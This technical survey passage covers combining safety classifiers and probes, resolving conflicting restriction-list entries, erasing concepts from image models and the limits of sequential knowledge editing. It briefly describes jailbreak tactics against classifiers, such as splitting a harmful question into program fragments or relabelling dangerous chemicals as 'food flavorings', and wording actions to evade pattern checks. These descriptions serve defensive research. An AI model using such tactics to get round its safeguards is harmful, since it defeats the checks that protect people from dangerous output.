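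Making a check more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the combined result either. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern set's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed. Yang's test didn't include actions adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could word actions to avoid matching them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines two kinds of check to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues helped to develop it. The first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe and the classifier ranked attempted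 jailbreaks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which helps to explain why combining them worked well.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| one check on request and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
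| two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the last system needs less computation. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is well below the 0.38% in Anthropic's 2025 study, but a newer version of that study's design, shown in the first row, had already reached 0.073%. The last system's robustness figure is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Its refusal rate is for one group of related harms, so a developer who built 200 such systems for unrelated subjects would face the 9.5% total.

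A system can screen requests with a long list's broader concepts before checking the detailed entries. According to OpenAI, small, fast classifiers first determine whether content concerns a domain such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then applies a detailed taxonomy. Suppose the first stage sends 5% of harmless requests to the second, and the detailed entries would flag 9.5% of harmless requests if they were checked against all of them. If the two stages err independently, the system wrongly flags 5% × 9.5%, or about 0.5%, of harmless requests. In practice the rate will probably be higher, because the two stages tend to err on the same requests, but it can't exceed 5%.

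The second stage cannot catch what the first one misses. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this problem in another field, the detection of pop-ups that cover web pages, by putting a lightweight detector in front of its main model. To keep every real pop-up, the detector had to forward 98.9% of the pages. When it forwarded only half, about a third of the pop-ups were lost. A first stage can save work without missing many harmful items only if it ranks them well above most harmless ones.

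### When entries call for different actions

Overlapping entries cause few problems if they all trigger the same action, but actions often differ. For example, Anthropic blocks some high-risk requests to Claude Opus 5 and sends others to a less capable model. A request may also fall under one entry that blocks it and another that permits it.

Suppose someone writes "My budgerigar has eaten chocolate. What should I do?" to the parrot-averse assistant from the worked entry, and three of the assistant's entries apply.

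| Entry | Action |
|---|---|
| parrots | decline |
| veterinary advice | answer, and recommend calling a vet |
| urgent care for parrots | answer |

Three common rules for resolving the conflict give three different results.

| Rule | Entry that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| most severe action wins | parrots | decline |
| most specific entry wins | urgent care for parrots | answer |
| fixed priority, with animal health first | veterinary advice | answer, and recommend calling a vet |

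Applying the most severe action is simple and fails safely, but it makes permissions useless. The entry for urgent care can never take effect, because every request it covers also falls under "parrots".

Giving priority to the most specific entry makes exceptions work. This rule needs a correct hierarchy, and it doesn't resolve overlaps where neither entry contains the other, as with "car" and "red object". It also gives people a reason to disguise a request as the exception. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, once policies included exceptions, these caused the largest share of errors for most models.

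A fixed priority order always gives an answer when entries conflict, as long as no two share a rank. But someone has to rank all the entries, and 200 entries form 19,900 pairs that might conflict. A rank also applies to a whole entry, even if it suits only some of the requests the entry covers.

Applying any of these rules in ordinary software is safer than leaving them to a language model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put the system's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's last. In a test where a user tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the larger version obeyed the system's instruction 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, though OpenAI doesn't intend these models for chatting with users. A priority enforced by software would not fail in this way. For software to resolve a conflict between entries, the classifier has to report every entry that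 applies, because a single best label, as in *GSPR*, hides the conflict.

A developer can also combine the rules by applying a few absolute prohibitions first, such as those that Anthropic keeps even for verified users. For other conflicts, the developer can apply the more specific entry where one contains the other, and the more severe action elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models apply exceptions but didn't compare conflict rules, so the case for this arrangement rests on reasoning about examples.

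### Concepts that are harmful only in combination

Some content is harmful only because of how its parts combine. A developer may allow an image model to draw children and to draw people drinking wine, but not to draw a child drinking wine. Restricting either concept alone would block far too many acceptable images, so the entry has to cover the intersection of the two concepts, A ∩ B.

Checking for both parts is a start, but requiring two detections causes more misses than requiring one. If each detector finds its concept 95% of the time, independently of the other, they find both only about 90% of the time. Like a rule that combines facets, the check also ignores how the parts relate, so it would flag a picture of a child at dinner next to a parent with a glass of wine.

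Attackers can create combinations deliberately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who scatter a harmful question across a computer program in harmless-looking fragments and ask the model to reassemble it. Others have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request. Anthropic responded by checking the request and the answer together. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, though this comparison is based on 13 weaknesses in the old system and two in the new one.

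Research on image models mostly concerns prompts that contain several restricted concepts, which is a different problem. *Concept Corrector* (2025) describes a method that removes concepts while the model generates an image. The researchers tested it on 100 prompts that combined at least two of six targets, including nudity, birds, couches and Van Gogh's style. The method removed every target except "shock" better than rival methods did.

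*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another method that leaves the weights unchanged. Its average success rate fell only from 73.6% to 73.1% when it suppressed seven kinds of harmful content at once instead of one at a time, while the rate for a rival method, SAFREE, fell from 54.5% to 41.9%. Handling related concepts together can help, such as when a violent scene also shows self-harm. The method checks both the prompt and the picture as it forms. Removing the picture check worsened results on self-harm and hate, which prompts often only hint at, and removing the prompt check worsened results on illegal acts and harassment.

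In both studies, each target was unwanted by itself. To test a restriction on children drinking wine, researchers would also need to prompt for children and wine separately and check that the model still draws each.

Jin, Han and Kim (2026), in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, come closer to this with models that answer questions about pictures. They define a forbidden category by the pairing of a picture with an instruction, so the same picture may be acceptable with a different question. Their system, CORE (Concept-aware Refuser), works as follows:

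1. A language model describes each category in finer concepts, some visual ("demonstrators raising placards") and some about what the user wants.
2. Small added modules score how well the picture and the instruction match each concept.
3. Another module learns which combinations of concepts belong to which category, and reduces the scores of the rest.
4. The system uses the adjusted scores to choose among 20 "refusers", modules that steer the model towards a suitable refusal.
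5. The system weakens the refusers' effect when a request has little in common with the forbidden categories.

To judge how closely a new group of categories resembles an earlier one, CORE calculates

r = σ(s_image × s_text)

where s_image and s_text measure the similarity of their visual and textual concepts, and σ is a function that rises with its input. Because the formula multiplies the similarities, similar pictures count for little if the instructions have nothing in common.

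The researchers restricted 140 categories in 16 steps. Sixty of the categories came from a safety benchmark and 80 from a collection of images. At the end, CORE gave a suitable refusal to 90.7% of forbidden requests and answered 88.0% of permitted ones, compared with 73.0% and 81.8% for the best rival. CORE still refused 12% of permitted requests, but these came from the same two collections as the forbidden ones and were probably harder to tell apart from them than ordinary requests would be.

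With the module that learns the combinations switched off, CORE's suitable refusals fell from 86.2% to 71.1% and its answers to permitted requests from 92.9% to 86.8%. Without its last step, CORE still refused most forbidden requests but answered only 7.7% of permitted ones, because a partial match was enough to trigger a refusal.

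## Why do successive removals from one model interfere with each other?

Each edit to a model's weights can cause unintended changes, and these accumulate when a developer edits the same model repeatedly. After enough edits, an image model may fail to draw things that aren't on the list.

Wu and colleagues traced how this damage builds up in image models and designed CEASE (Continual Erasure via Adaptive Subspace Editing) to limit it.

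### Joint and successive removal

CEASE builds on the edit described earlier, which changes a weight matrix W by the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)T − WA‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

where T holds the targets, A their replacements and K the concepts to keep. This is a closed-form edit, which means that a formula gives the best Δ directly, without any training.

In a joint removal, T holds all N targets, and a single Δ has to suit them all. In a successive removal, T holds one target at a time. If W₀ is the original matrix, the final one is

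W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N

Every step protects the same finite set K, but no step corrects what earlier edits did to concepts outside K.

Joint removal has limits too. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced UCE, an early joint method, in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* and used it to redirect artists' styles to "art". From a list of 1,000 artists, they erased some and put the rest in the retain set. With 100 artists erased, pictures on general subjects matched their prompts almost as well as before (a CLIP score of 30.1, down from 31.3). With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.1. They also noticed that two training-based methods tended to damage the model more when applied one target at a time.

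Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared successive and joint removal in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In separate tests, they removed 12 artistic styles and 12 objects from a version of Stable Diffusion. Successive removal kept suppressing the targets, but the model rapidly lost the ability to draw other things. Joint removal preserved much more of that ability.

The researchers also measured how far the weights had moved from their original values. The distance grew with every successive edit but stayed nearly constant for joint removal, however many concepts it covered. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because in a follow-up test the successively edited weights had still moved much further by the sixth concept, when both approaches had used 2,100 training steps.

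Lee and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the loss of quality. The bound grows with the model's distance from the original, so a model close to the original loses little quality, but a distant one does not necessarily lose much.

Joint removal takes more work when requests arrive over time, because each new request means starting again from the original weights and repeating the earlier removals. For 12 requests arriving one at a time, the developer would carry out 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 removals instead of 12.

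### How small disturbances add up

A single closed-form edit has a simple structure. Let t be the representation of one target and a that of its replacement. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

Δ(ttᵀ + KKᵀ) = W(a − t)tᵀ

If M stands for ttᵀ + KKᵀ and has an inverse (editors can add a small constant to its diagonal to ensure this), then

Δ = uvᵀ, with u = W(a − t) and v = M⁻¹t

This is an outer product, a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The column u, called the output direction, determines how the edit shifts the signals that steer the picture. The row vᵀ, called the activation pattern, determines how strongly each prompt triggers that shift. SPEED, the closed-form method that CEASE extends, adds further matrices to the formula, but its edits keep this structure when the target is a single token.

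For a prompt with representation c, the edit changes the output by

Δc = u(vᵀc)

The prompt's activation, vᵀc, should be close to 1 for the target and close to 0 for everything else. The retain set keeps it near 0 for the concepts in K, but it might be 0.1 for an unprotected prompt.

Let xᵢ be the activation of edit i on an unprotected prompt. After N edits, the total change is x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_N u_N, and its squared length is

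Σ xᵢ²‖uᵢ‖² + Σ xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ · uⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different edits. The first sum has N terms and the second has N(N − 1), so the second can grow roughly with N². The dot product uᵢ · uⱼ measures how far two edits push the output in the same direction.

Suppose, using invented values, that every activation is 0.1, every output direction has length 1, and every pair of directions has an overlap of 0.05.

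| Edits | Separate effects | Effects of overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| 21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.225 | 1.725 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.95 | 5.95 |

With ten edits, the overlap adds less than the separate effects do. With 100, it adds almost five times as much as the separate effects, although each edit is no worse than before. A test of the first ten edits would therefore give too optimistic a picture of a list that will grow to 100.

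The example assumes all the activations have the same sign. If 50 of the 100 were 0.1 and the other 50 were −0.1, the pairs would almost cancel and the total would be 0.95. With a 60/40 split, the total would be 1.15. The total therefore grows fast only if the edits push an unprotected prompt in similar directions and with mostly matching signs.

### Shared replacements and overlapping edits

Wu and colleagues identify two sources of this accumulation. One is the shared replacement. Any unprotected prompt can be split into a part that lies along the replacement and a remainder r at right angles to it:

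c = sa + r

The activation of edit i is then

xᵢ = s(vᵢᵀa) + vᵢᵀr

If 100 celebrities are all replaced with "person", the same a appears in every edit. Edits that disturb "person" in the same way will therefore add up for every prompt that involves people, such as a crowd at a railway station, even if the prompt is unrelated to any of the celebrities.

The other source of interference is overlap between output directions. Since uᵢ = W(a − tᵢ), similar targets produce similar directions. The formula also implies that using the same replacement for every target adds to the overlap, because every direction then contains Wa.

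Experiments with other methods support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues found that removing different targets changed the weights in highly correlated ways when the targets had the same replacement. They concluded that the edit mainly writes the replacement over the target, so the replacement largely determines which weights change.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes a method that first locates each concept in a particular block of the network. Nudity and Van Gogh's style were in different blocks, and removing both worked as well as removing either alone. "Church" and "parachute" were in the same block, and removing both lowered the success rate for "church" from 80% to 64%. Picture quality got worse for both pairs. This is limited evidence that sharing a block caused the lower success rate, because the comparison covers only two pairs of very different concepts.

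Later removals can also spoil earlier ones. When 100 celebrities are removed one after another, the first name is an unprotected prompt during each of the 99 later edits, and it probably resembles their targets. In Wu and colleagues' tests, some methods eventually produced noise for "Tom Cruise" instead of a portrait of an unknown person.

### Removing 100 celebrities

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED, one for each source of interference:

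1. Each edit must leave the output for the replacement unchanged, so Δᵢa = 0. This makes vᵢᵀa zero, and the part of the disturbance that comes through the replacement disappears for every prompt.
2. The program adds up all earlier edits and finds the main output directions of the total. If those edits already disturb the new target substantially, the program removes the part of the new edit that lies in these directions. This makes uᵢ · uⱼ small.

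The second constraint needs only the sum of the earlier edits, so the developer doesn't have to store each one. Even if both constraints worked perfectly, the separate effects would remain and grow with N.

To test CEASE, the researchers removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another. They then generated pictures for 1,000 unrelated captions and compared them with the original model's pictures using FID (Fréchet inception distance), which is 0 when two sets of pictures have the same statistics and rises as they differ more. They also tested whether an image-recognition model could identify the 100 erased celebrities and 100 others that the edited model was meant to keep.

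| Method | FID on unrelated prompts | Retained celebrities recognised | Erased celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| no editing | 0 | 70.6% | 88.0% |
| UCE | 241.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPEED | 107.2 | 54.4% | 0.3% |
| Sculpting Memory | 47.5 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| CEASE | 46.2 | 65.9% | 3.5% |

UCE's perfect score on erased celebrities is meaningless because the model could no longer draw any recognisable celebrity. Sculpting Memory, a training-based method for removing many concepts, almost matched CEASE on unrelated prompts but also removed nearly all the celebrities it was meant to keep. A developer who tested only unrelated prompts would have missed this loss.

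The constraint on the replacement had the larger effect. Alone, it reduced SPEED's FID from 107.2 to 48.6, while the constraint on output directions alone reduced it to 59.7. Using both reduced it to 46.2, so the two effects overlap heavily, which fits the idea that a shared replacement also makes output directions more alike. All 100 celebrities had the same replacement here, so the constraint on the replacement may matter less for a more varied list.

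In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed 100 celebrities from the same model jointly, in a single edit. The FID was 45.0 for SPEED and 185.5 for UCE, both lower than after successive removal. CEASE therefore brought successive editing to about the level of a joint SPEED edit, though comparisons between the two studies are rough. Concept Ablation, a training-based method, had a higher FID after joint removal (235.3) than after successive removal (50.7), perhaps because the two groups trained it differently.

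Wu and colleagues also removed 100 artistic styles, and separately 100 objects and characters.

| Method | Styles: FID on unrelated prompts | Styles: FID on retained styles | Objects: FID on unrelated prompts | Retained objects recognised | Erased objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no editing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| UCE | 228.0 | 210.5 | 276.3 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| SPEED | 188.8 | 197.4 | 78.0 | 66.2% | 5.7% |
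| CEASE | 50.3 | 38.7 | 62.1 | 71.0% | 11.8% |

CEASE preserved more than SPEED in both tests, most clearly for styles, but it also left twice as many erased objects recognisable. Pictures on unrelated subjects still changed noticeably (FID of 46 to 62), though they matched their captions fairly well, with CLIP scores between 25.3 and 26.2, compared with 26.5 before editing.

CEASE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text model to interpret prompts. After CEASE, 34.2% of erased celebrities were still recognisable, compared with 12.2% after SPEED. CEASE also kept slightly fewer of the other celebrities (69.6%, compared with 72.0% for SPEED), although its FID was a little better. SPEED would have been the better choice there for a list meant mainly for removal.

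Accumulated disturbance also doesn't fully explain the interference. Wu and colleagues measured the disturbance after each edit and found that it grew steadily with SPEED and stayed lower with CEASE. But several other methods had less disturbance than CEASE and still produced worse pictures. The measure covers only one kind of weight matrix, so it can help explain why CEASE improves on SPEED but can't rank unrelated methods.

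### Other ways to limit the damage

Lee and colleagues tested three other methods that try to keep the weights close to the original: a penalty on large changes, edits confined to the most relevant weights, and merging, in which the developer removes each concept from a fresh copy of the model and combines the copies. All three helped, especially with content unlike the targets. But when the researchers moved the weights gradually from the original model to an edited one, the target often stayed unchanged and then vanished abruptly, so merging that dilutes an edit too much could bring its target back.

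None of these measures fully protected concepts similar to the targets. When the researchers removed the style "Abstractionism", the styles whose names had the most similar representations degraded most. To protect such concepts, the researchers asked a language model to list concepts related to the target, then removed the part of each training update that would disturb them. This protected similar styles and objects better than the general measures did, and combining the two approaches helped further.

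*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods on ten successive removals, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples and Van Gogh's style. Its own method, LACU, chooses a replacement for each prompt instead of for each concept. For example, it might replace an apple on a cutting board with another red fruit, and an Apple logo on a laptop with another company's logo. It picks the candidate prompt that the current model treats most like the original, so the edit can be small. LACU also trains the model to preserve the target's nearest neighbours.

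The table compares LACU with three other methods. DUGE is an early method for successive removal, from *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025).

| Method | Related concepts kept after 1 removal | Related concepts kept after 10 | Unrelated concepts kept after 10 | Targets forgotten after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 65% | 8% | 5% | 96% |
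| MACE | 69% | 3% | 2% | 97% |
| DUGE | 70% | 62% | 73% | 74% |
| LACU | 84% | 72% | 87% | 90% |

UCE, MACE and DUGE kept related concepts almost equally well after one removal, so testing a single entry would not have distinguished them.

In another comparison, LACU kept 41% of related concepts after ten removals when it used fixed, generic replacements, and 74% when it used the nearest ones. After one removal, the fixed replacements had been slightly better, at 88% compared with 84%. The comparison also varied the choice of neighbours to protect, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the replacements. LACU takes about an hour per removal on three high-end processors, while CEASE takes about 13 seconds on one.

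A developer can avoid accumulated weight changes by instead adjusting the model's internal signals as it generates each picture. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind, which lets the developer switch each removal on or off, or combine several. On openly released models, though, users can also switch these controls off.

Overlap between concepts still causes damage. With an earlier method of this type, removing the cartoon character Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. RASteer reduces this damage by subtracting some of what the target concept shares with the concepts to keep, though subtracting all of it can leave the target recognisable.

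In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) found similar trade-offs with another method that leaves the weights unchanged. When they suppressed three cartoon characters instead of one, the FID for Pikachu, which they wanted to keep, rose from 4.7 to 6.9. The method also suppressed Mickey Mouse less completely than a competing method did.

### What this means for a list

A developer who edits weights should keep the original model and, where possible, redo the removals for the whole list from it whenever an entry changes. Lee and colleagues' experiments support joint removal for up to 12 concepts. For longer lists, this advice is partly an inference, because Wu and colleagues compared only successive edits. Redoing the removals takes little extra time with a closed-form method, since SPEED removed 100 celebrities in five seconds. It should also make deleting an entry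 easier, because no later edit depends on that entry.

Recomputation takes more compute with training-based methods, which is a reason to batch requests. If 100 requests arrive one at a time, recomputing the list after each takes 5,050 removals. Recomputing it after every tenth request takes 550. Some methods also remove a batch almost as quickly as a single concept. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that its method took 6.0 minutes to remove one object and 6.7 to remove 20. But a new restriction has to wait for the next batch, so urgent entries may need a temporary filter.

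Similar targets can interfere with each other even when a single edit removes them all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forget Many, Forget Right* that the targets can require conflicting changes to the weights. Their method finds the directions in which the targets' representations overlap most and limits changes along them.

Similar entries therefore need attention out of proportion to their number. Lee and colleagues tested the link between similarity and damage. The formula implies that merging duplicates and near-synonyms before editing should reduce interference, though nobody has tested this on a whole list. In the numerical example, reducing 100 edits to 50 cuts the effects of overlap from 4.95 to about 1.2. Grouping related concepts under a parent, as Tu and colleagues did, also reduces the number of separate changes.

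Each entry should also record its replacement. Wu and colleagues' tests support protecting a replacement that many entries share. It is less clear whether entries should share replacements. Lee and colleagues suggest that sharing one may confine the changes to fewer weights, while using many may spread them through the model, but they didn't compare whole lists of each kind.

A replacement can also become a target later. If "apple" redirects to "orange" and someone then restricts oranges, the old redirect leads to restricted content. LACU avoids this by choosing replacements again at every step, and George and colleagues found that it could still remove concepts that had earlier served as replacements. If the replacements are fixed, a program could check each one against the list before every edit.

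Adding every neighbour to the retain set is not a complete solution. SPEED allows changes only in directions that the retained concepts don't use:

free directions = length of a representation − number of independent retained directions

If a representation has 768 numbers and the retain set uses 700 independent directions, only 68 directions remain for all the edits. Li and colleagues therefore limit the retain set to the concepts that an edit would disturb most. When they removed Van Gogh's style, this filter reduced the average FID for four other styles from 48.2 to 38.0. A developer should measure which of an entry's neighbours and related terms an edit affects.

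The order of the entries seems to matter less, at least for CEASE. Its FID on unrelated prompts averaged 46.3 across five random orders of the 100 celebrities, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Methods that accumulate more interference could be more sensitive to order.

*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) notes that further training on harmless data can undo removals from image models too. Developers should therefore retest old entries after any change to the weights, including changes unrelated to the list.

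## How many edits can a language model take before it degrades?

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a language model's weights, usually to correct or update them. For example, an edit might change the name a model gives when asked who is president of the United States. Editing replaces an answer rather than restricting a concept, so its lessons apply to restriction lists only by analogy. The analogy is useful because researchers have made thousands of fact edits to a single model. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of successive unlearning in language models usually cover fewer than ten requests.

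The limit depends on the method, the model and the facts being edited. Some models fail after 25 edits and others still work after 10,000.

### How an edit changes a fact

The best-known methods treat a weight matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. A vector k, called the key, represents the subject of a fact, and Wk is the value that the model retrieves for it. The editor chooses a new value that produces the new answer, then looks for a change Δ to the matrix. Let K₁ hold the keys to edit, V₁ their new values and K₀ the keys of knowledge to keep. A widely used method called MEMIT minimises

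‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term installs the new facts, the second protects the old ones, and λ sets the balance between them. The closed-form edits to image models have the same structure. An older method, ROME, writes one fact at a time into one layer, while MEMIT spreads many facts over several layers. AlphaEdit allows changes only in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

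Researchers usually test whether the model gives the new answer (edit success), whether it also does so when the question is reworded (generality), and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same (locality).

### Ten stable rounds, then a collapse

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general language ability held up for about ten rounds, then fell rapidly until both were almost gone by round 20.

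The researchers explain this by splitting the original weight matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the portion of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and sends the result out along u. The parts with the largest σ are the matrix's dominant singular directions. When the researchers kept only the largest parts, which made up 5% of the sum of all σ values, the model retained about 63% of its performance on language tests. When they added equal amounts of random noise to different groups of directions, noise in the dominant ones damaged performance sharply, while noise in the weakest had little effect.

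Repeated editing gradually rotated the dominant directions, and by round 20 they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. To test this account, the researchers built REVIVE, which removes the part of each edit that involves a dominant direction. With REVIVE, MEMIT reached 83% edit success after 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, on a set of facts where MEMIT alone degrades rapidly. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing part of an edit also makes the edit smaller, which might itself reduce the damage.

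The similarity between the dominant part of the matrix and the original dropped sharply only after about round 15. The model's abilities had already been falling for five rounds by then, so the sharp drop came too late to serve as an early warning.

### Why tests of the edits miss the damage

A model can lose general ability even when the measures of editing look normal. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (September 2026) reported on five pairings of a model and an editing method, each after 1,000 edits. Three scored close to chance (25%) on MMLU, the general exam: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (24.3%), and an aggressive setting of LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters, on Mistral-7B (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%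 on MMLU, compared with 62.8% before editing.

Tests of edit success miss damage to a model's other abilities because they cover only the edited facts. Many also compare the probabilities of the old and new answers instead of having the model write an answer, and a model that has lost most of its abilities can still give the new answer a higher probability. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, had edited models write answers and used another model to judge their meaning. Under this test, every method that changed parameters scored well below the near-perfect results reported in earlier work, even after a single edit.

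A general exam can miss damage too. After 1,000 edits with a gentler LoRA setting, Qwen's MMLU score was unchanged. But when Anand gave the model a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one with each question, its accuracy was 47.1%, down from 59.2%. None of these questions concerned an edited fact. The test was deliberately hard, since real searches don't always return conflicting documents. The damage did show up in a simple measure, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text and had roughly tripled.

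### The evidence against a general law

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) first claimed that damage accumulates with weight editing in general, then withdrew the claim. With ROME, both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J lost all earlier edits and all locality within 25 edits. With MEMIT, GPT-J kept perfect scores at every recorded point of the same test.

The limit also varies with the model and the facts. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) tests up to 10,000 edits, made one at a time, with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and its own method, BetaEdit. All three methods included protection for past edits. The table shows edit success on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts.

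| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |

After 300 edits, all three methods scored between 96.8% and 99.3% on every model, so a short test would not have predicted any of these failures. On ZsRE, another collection of facts, MEMIT still had 93.2% edit success on LLaMA3 after 10,000 edits.

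The same number of edits can also involve different numbers of changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in only 20 changes to the weights, while Liu, Liu and Li changed the weights once for every edit. A developer who compares such results should count both the facts edited and the separate changes to the weights.

### How the remedies work

AlphaEdit protects earlier knowledge by multiplying each change Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the protected keys. These keys then produce the same values as before, because ΔPK₀ is also zero. In practice, the protected keys together have at least a small component in every direction, so no useful change leaves all their values the same. AlphaEdit therefore treats the directions with very small components as free. Liu, Liu and Li found that each edit slightly disturbs old knowledge through these directions.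 Over 2,000 edits, the disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

A developer can also regularise against past edits, which means penalising any change to the values of keys that earlier edits have used. For a new key k with residual r (the gap between the value it should have and the value it has), the change becomes

Δ = rkᵀ(kkᵀ + P₁ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where P₁ is the sum of kkᵀ over all earlier edits. This steers each edit away from directions that earlier ones have used, so the edits add up to a smaller total change. In one test on LLaMA3, a method without this protection had 0% edit success after 2,000 edits and had lost its general abilities. With the protection it had 95.6% edit success, and its MMLU score was almost the same as after 300 edits.

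BetaEdit restores the penalty for disturbing old knowledge and extends AlphaEdit's protected directions to cover past edits. Updating those directions takes a lot of computation, so BetaEdit does it only once every 1,000 edits. In a run of 5,000 edits with no updates, performance fell almost to zero.

A model that stays stable through many edits can still lose accuracy. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit, LLaMA3 gave the expected answer to 10.2% of questions about unrelated facts, down from 21.8% before editing. BetaEdit also depends on edits having different subjects. When the researchers attached each edit to the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, even BetaEdit failed within 2,000 edits. Restriction lists often contain several entries about one subject, such as malware, so they may resemble this harder case.

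A third remedy makes successive edits equal to one joint solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the change that would install all the edits at once:

Δ = BA⁻¹

Leaving out weighting constants, A is K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over all edits, and B is the sum of rkᵀ, with every residual r measured on the original weights W₀. A new edit adds one term to each sum, so the developer can calculate the new joint solution without storing every old edit. Their formula for moving from the current weights W to the next ones can be rearranged as

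W + (r − (W − W₀)k)kᵀA⁻¹

The term (W − W₀)k is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for the new key. Subtracting it limits the new edit to the change that is still needed. In principle, a developer could also withdraw an edit by subtracting its terms from A and B.

With this method, Qwen3-8B had 98.8% edit success after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. The developer has to keep the original weights, and rounding errors can accumulate over thousands of steps. The equivalence is exact only for edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets. MEMIT's usual procedure doesn't meet this condition, because changing an early layer alters the keys of later ones.

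Trimming each edit after calculating it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero, helped much less. When AlphaEdit had no protection for past edits, four such methods delayed its collapse by only a few hundred edits.

These tests leave out much of what a restriction list needs. They use short facts, and the edited fact is the right answer to most of their questions. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three collections, and ignoring the stored edits was never the only action that worked. Such questions can't test whether a restriction also blocks requests it should allow.

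### When disturbances add up and when directions drift

Liu and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on the size of the weights after t edits. The bound grows in proportion to t if past edits are not protected, but only like 1 + log t if they are, which is about 10 for 10,000 edits. For the joint solution, the bound is constant. These worst-case bounds assume that keys and residuals stay within fixed limits. Near a collapse, both can grow with the weights, so the weights can grow explosively. With regularised MEMIT, for instance, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as performance fell.

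Ren and colleagues studied the model's internal signals instead of its weights. Suppose the signals along some direction usually have size s, and an edit changes them by c. The relative distortion is

R = |c| / s

so the same change distorts a weak direction more than a strong one. If every edit pushes the signal the same way and the direction stays fixed, the distortion after T edits is T times the distortion after one. Suppose each edit distorts a direction by 1%. After 1,000 edits the distortion is ten times the usual signal. As with image models, pushes with mixed signs largely cancel, and if the signs are random the distortion is typically only about 32% of the signal.

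Ren and colleagues found that in real models the weak directions drift rapidly as edits accumulate. A calculation based on the original directions therefore no longer describes the model well, and the real damage may be worse than linear. Larger distortion correlated with lower edit success for MEMIT and ROME (rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86), but the correlation for AlphaEdit was weak and not statistically significant.

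Zhang and colleagues found the dominant directions to be the fragile ones, but they studied directions of the weight matrix and measured the effect on performance. Ren and colleagues studied directions of the signals and don't assume that the weak ones carry important information, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

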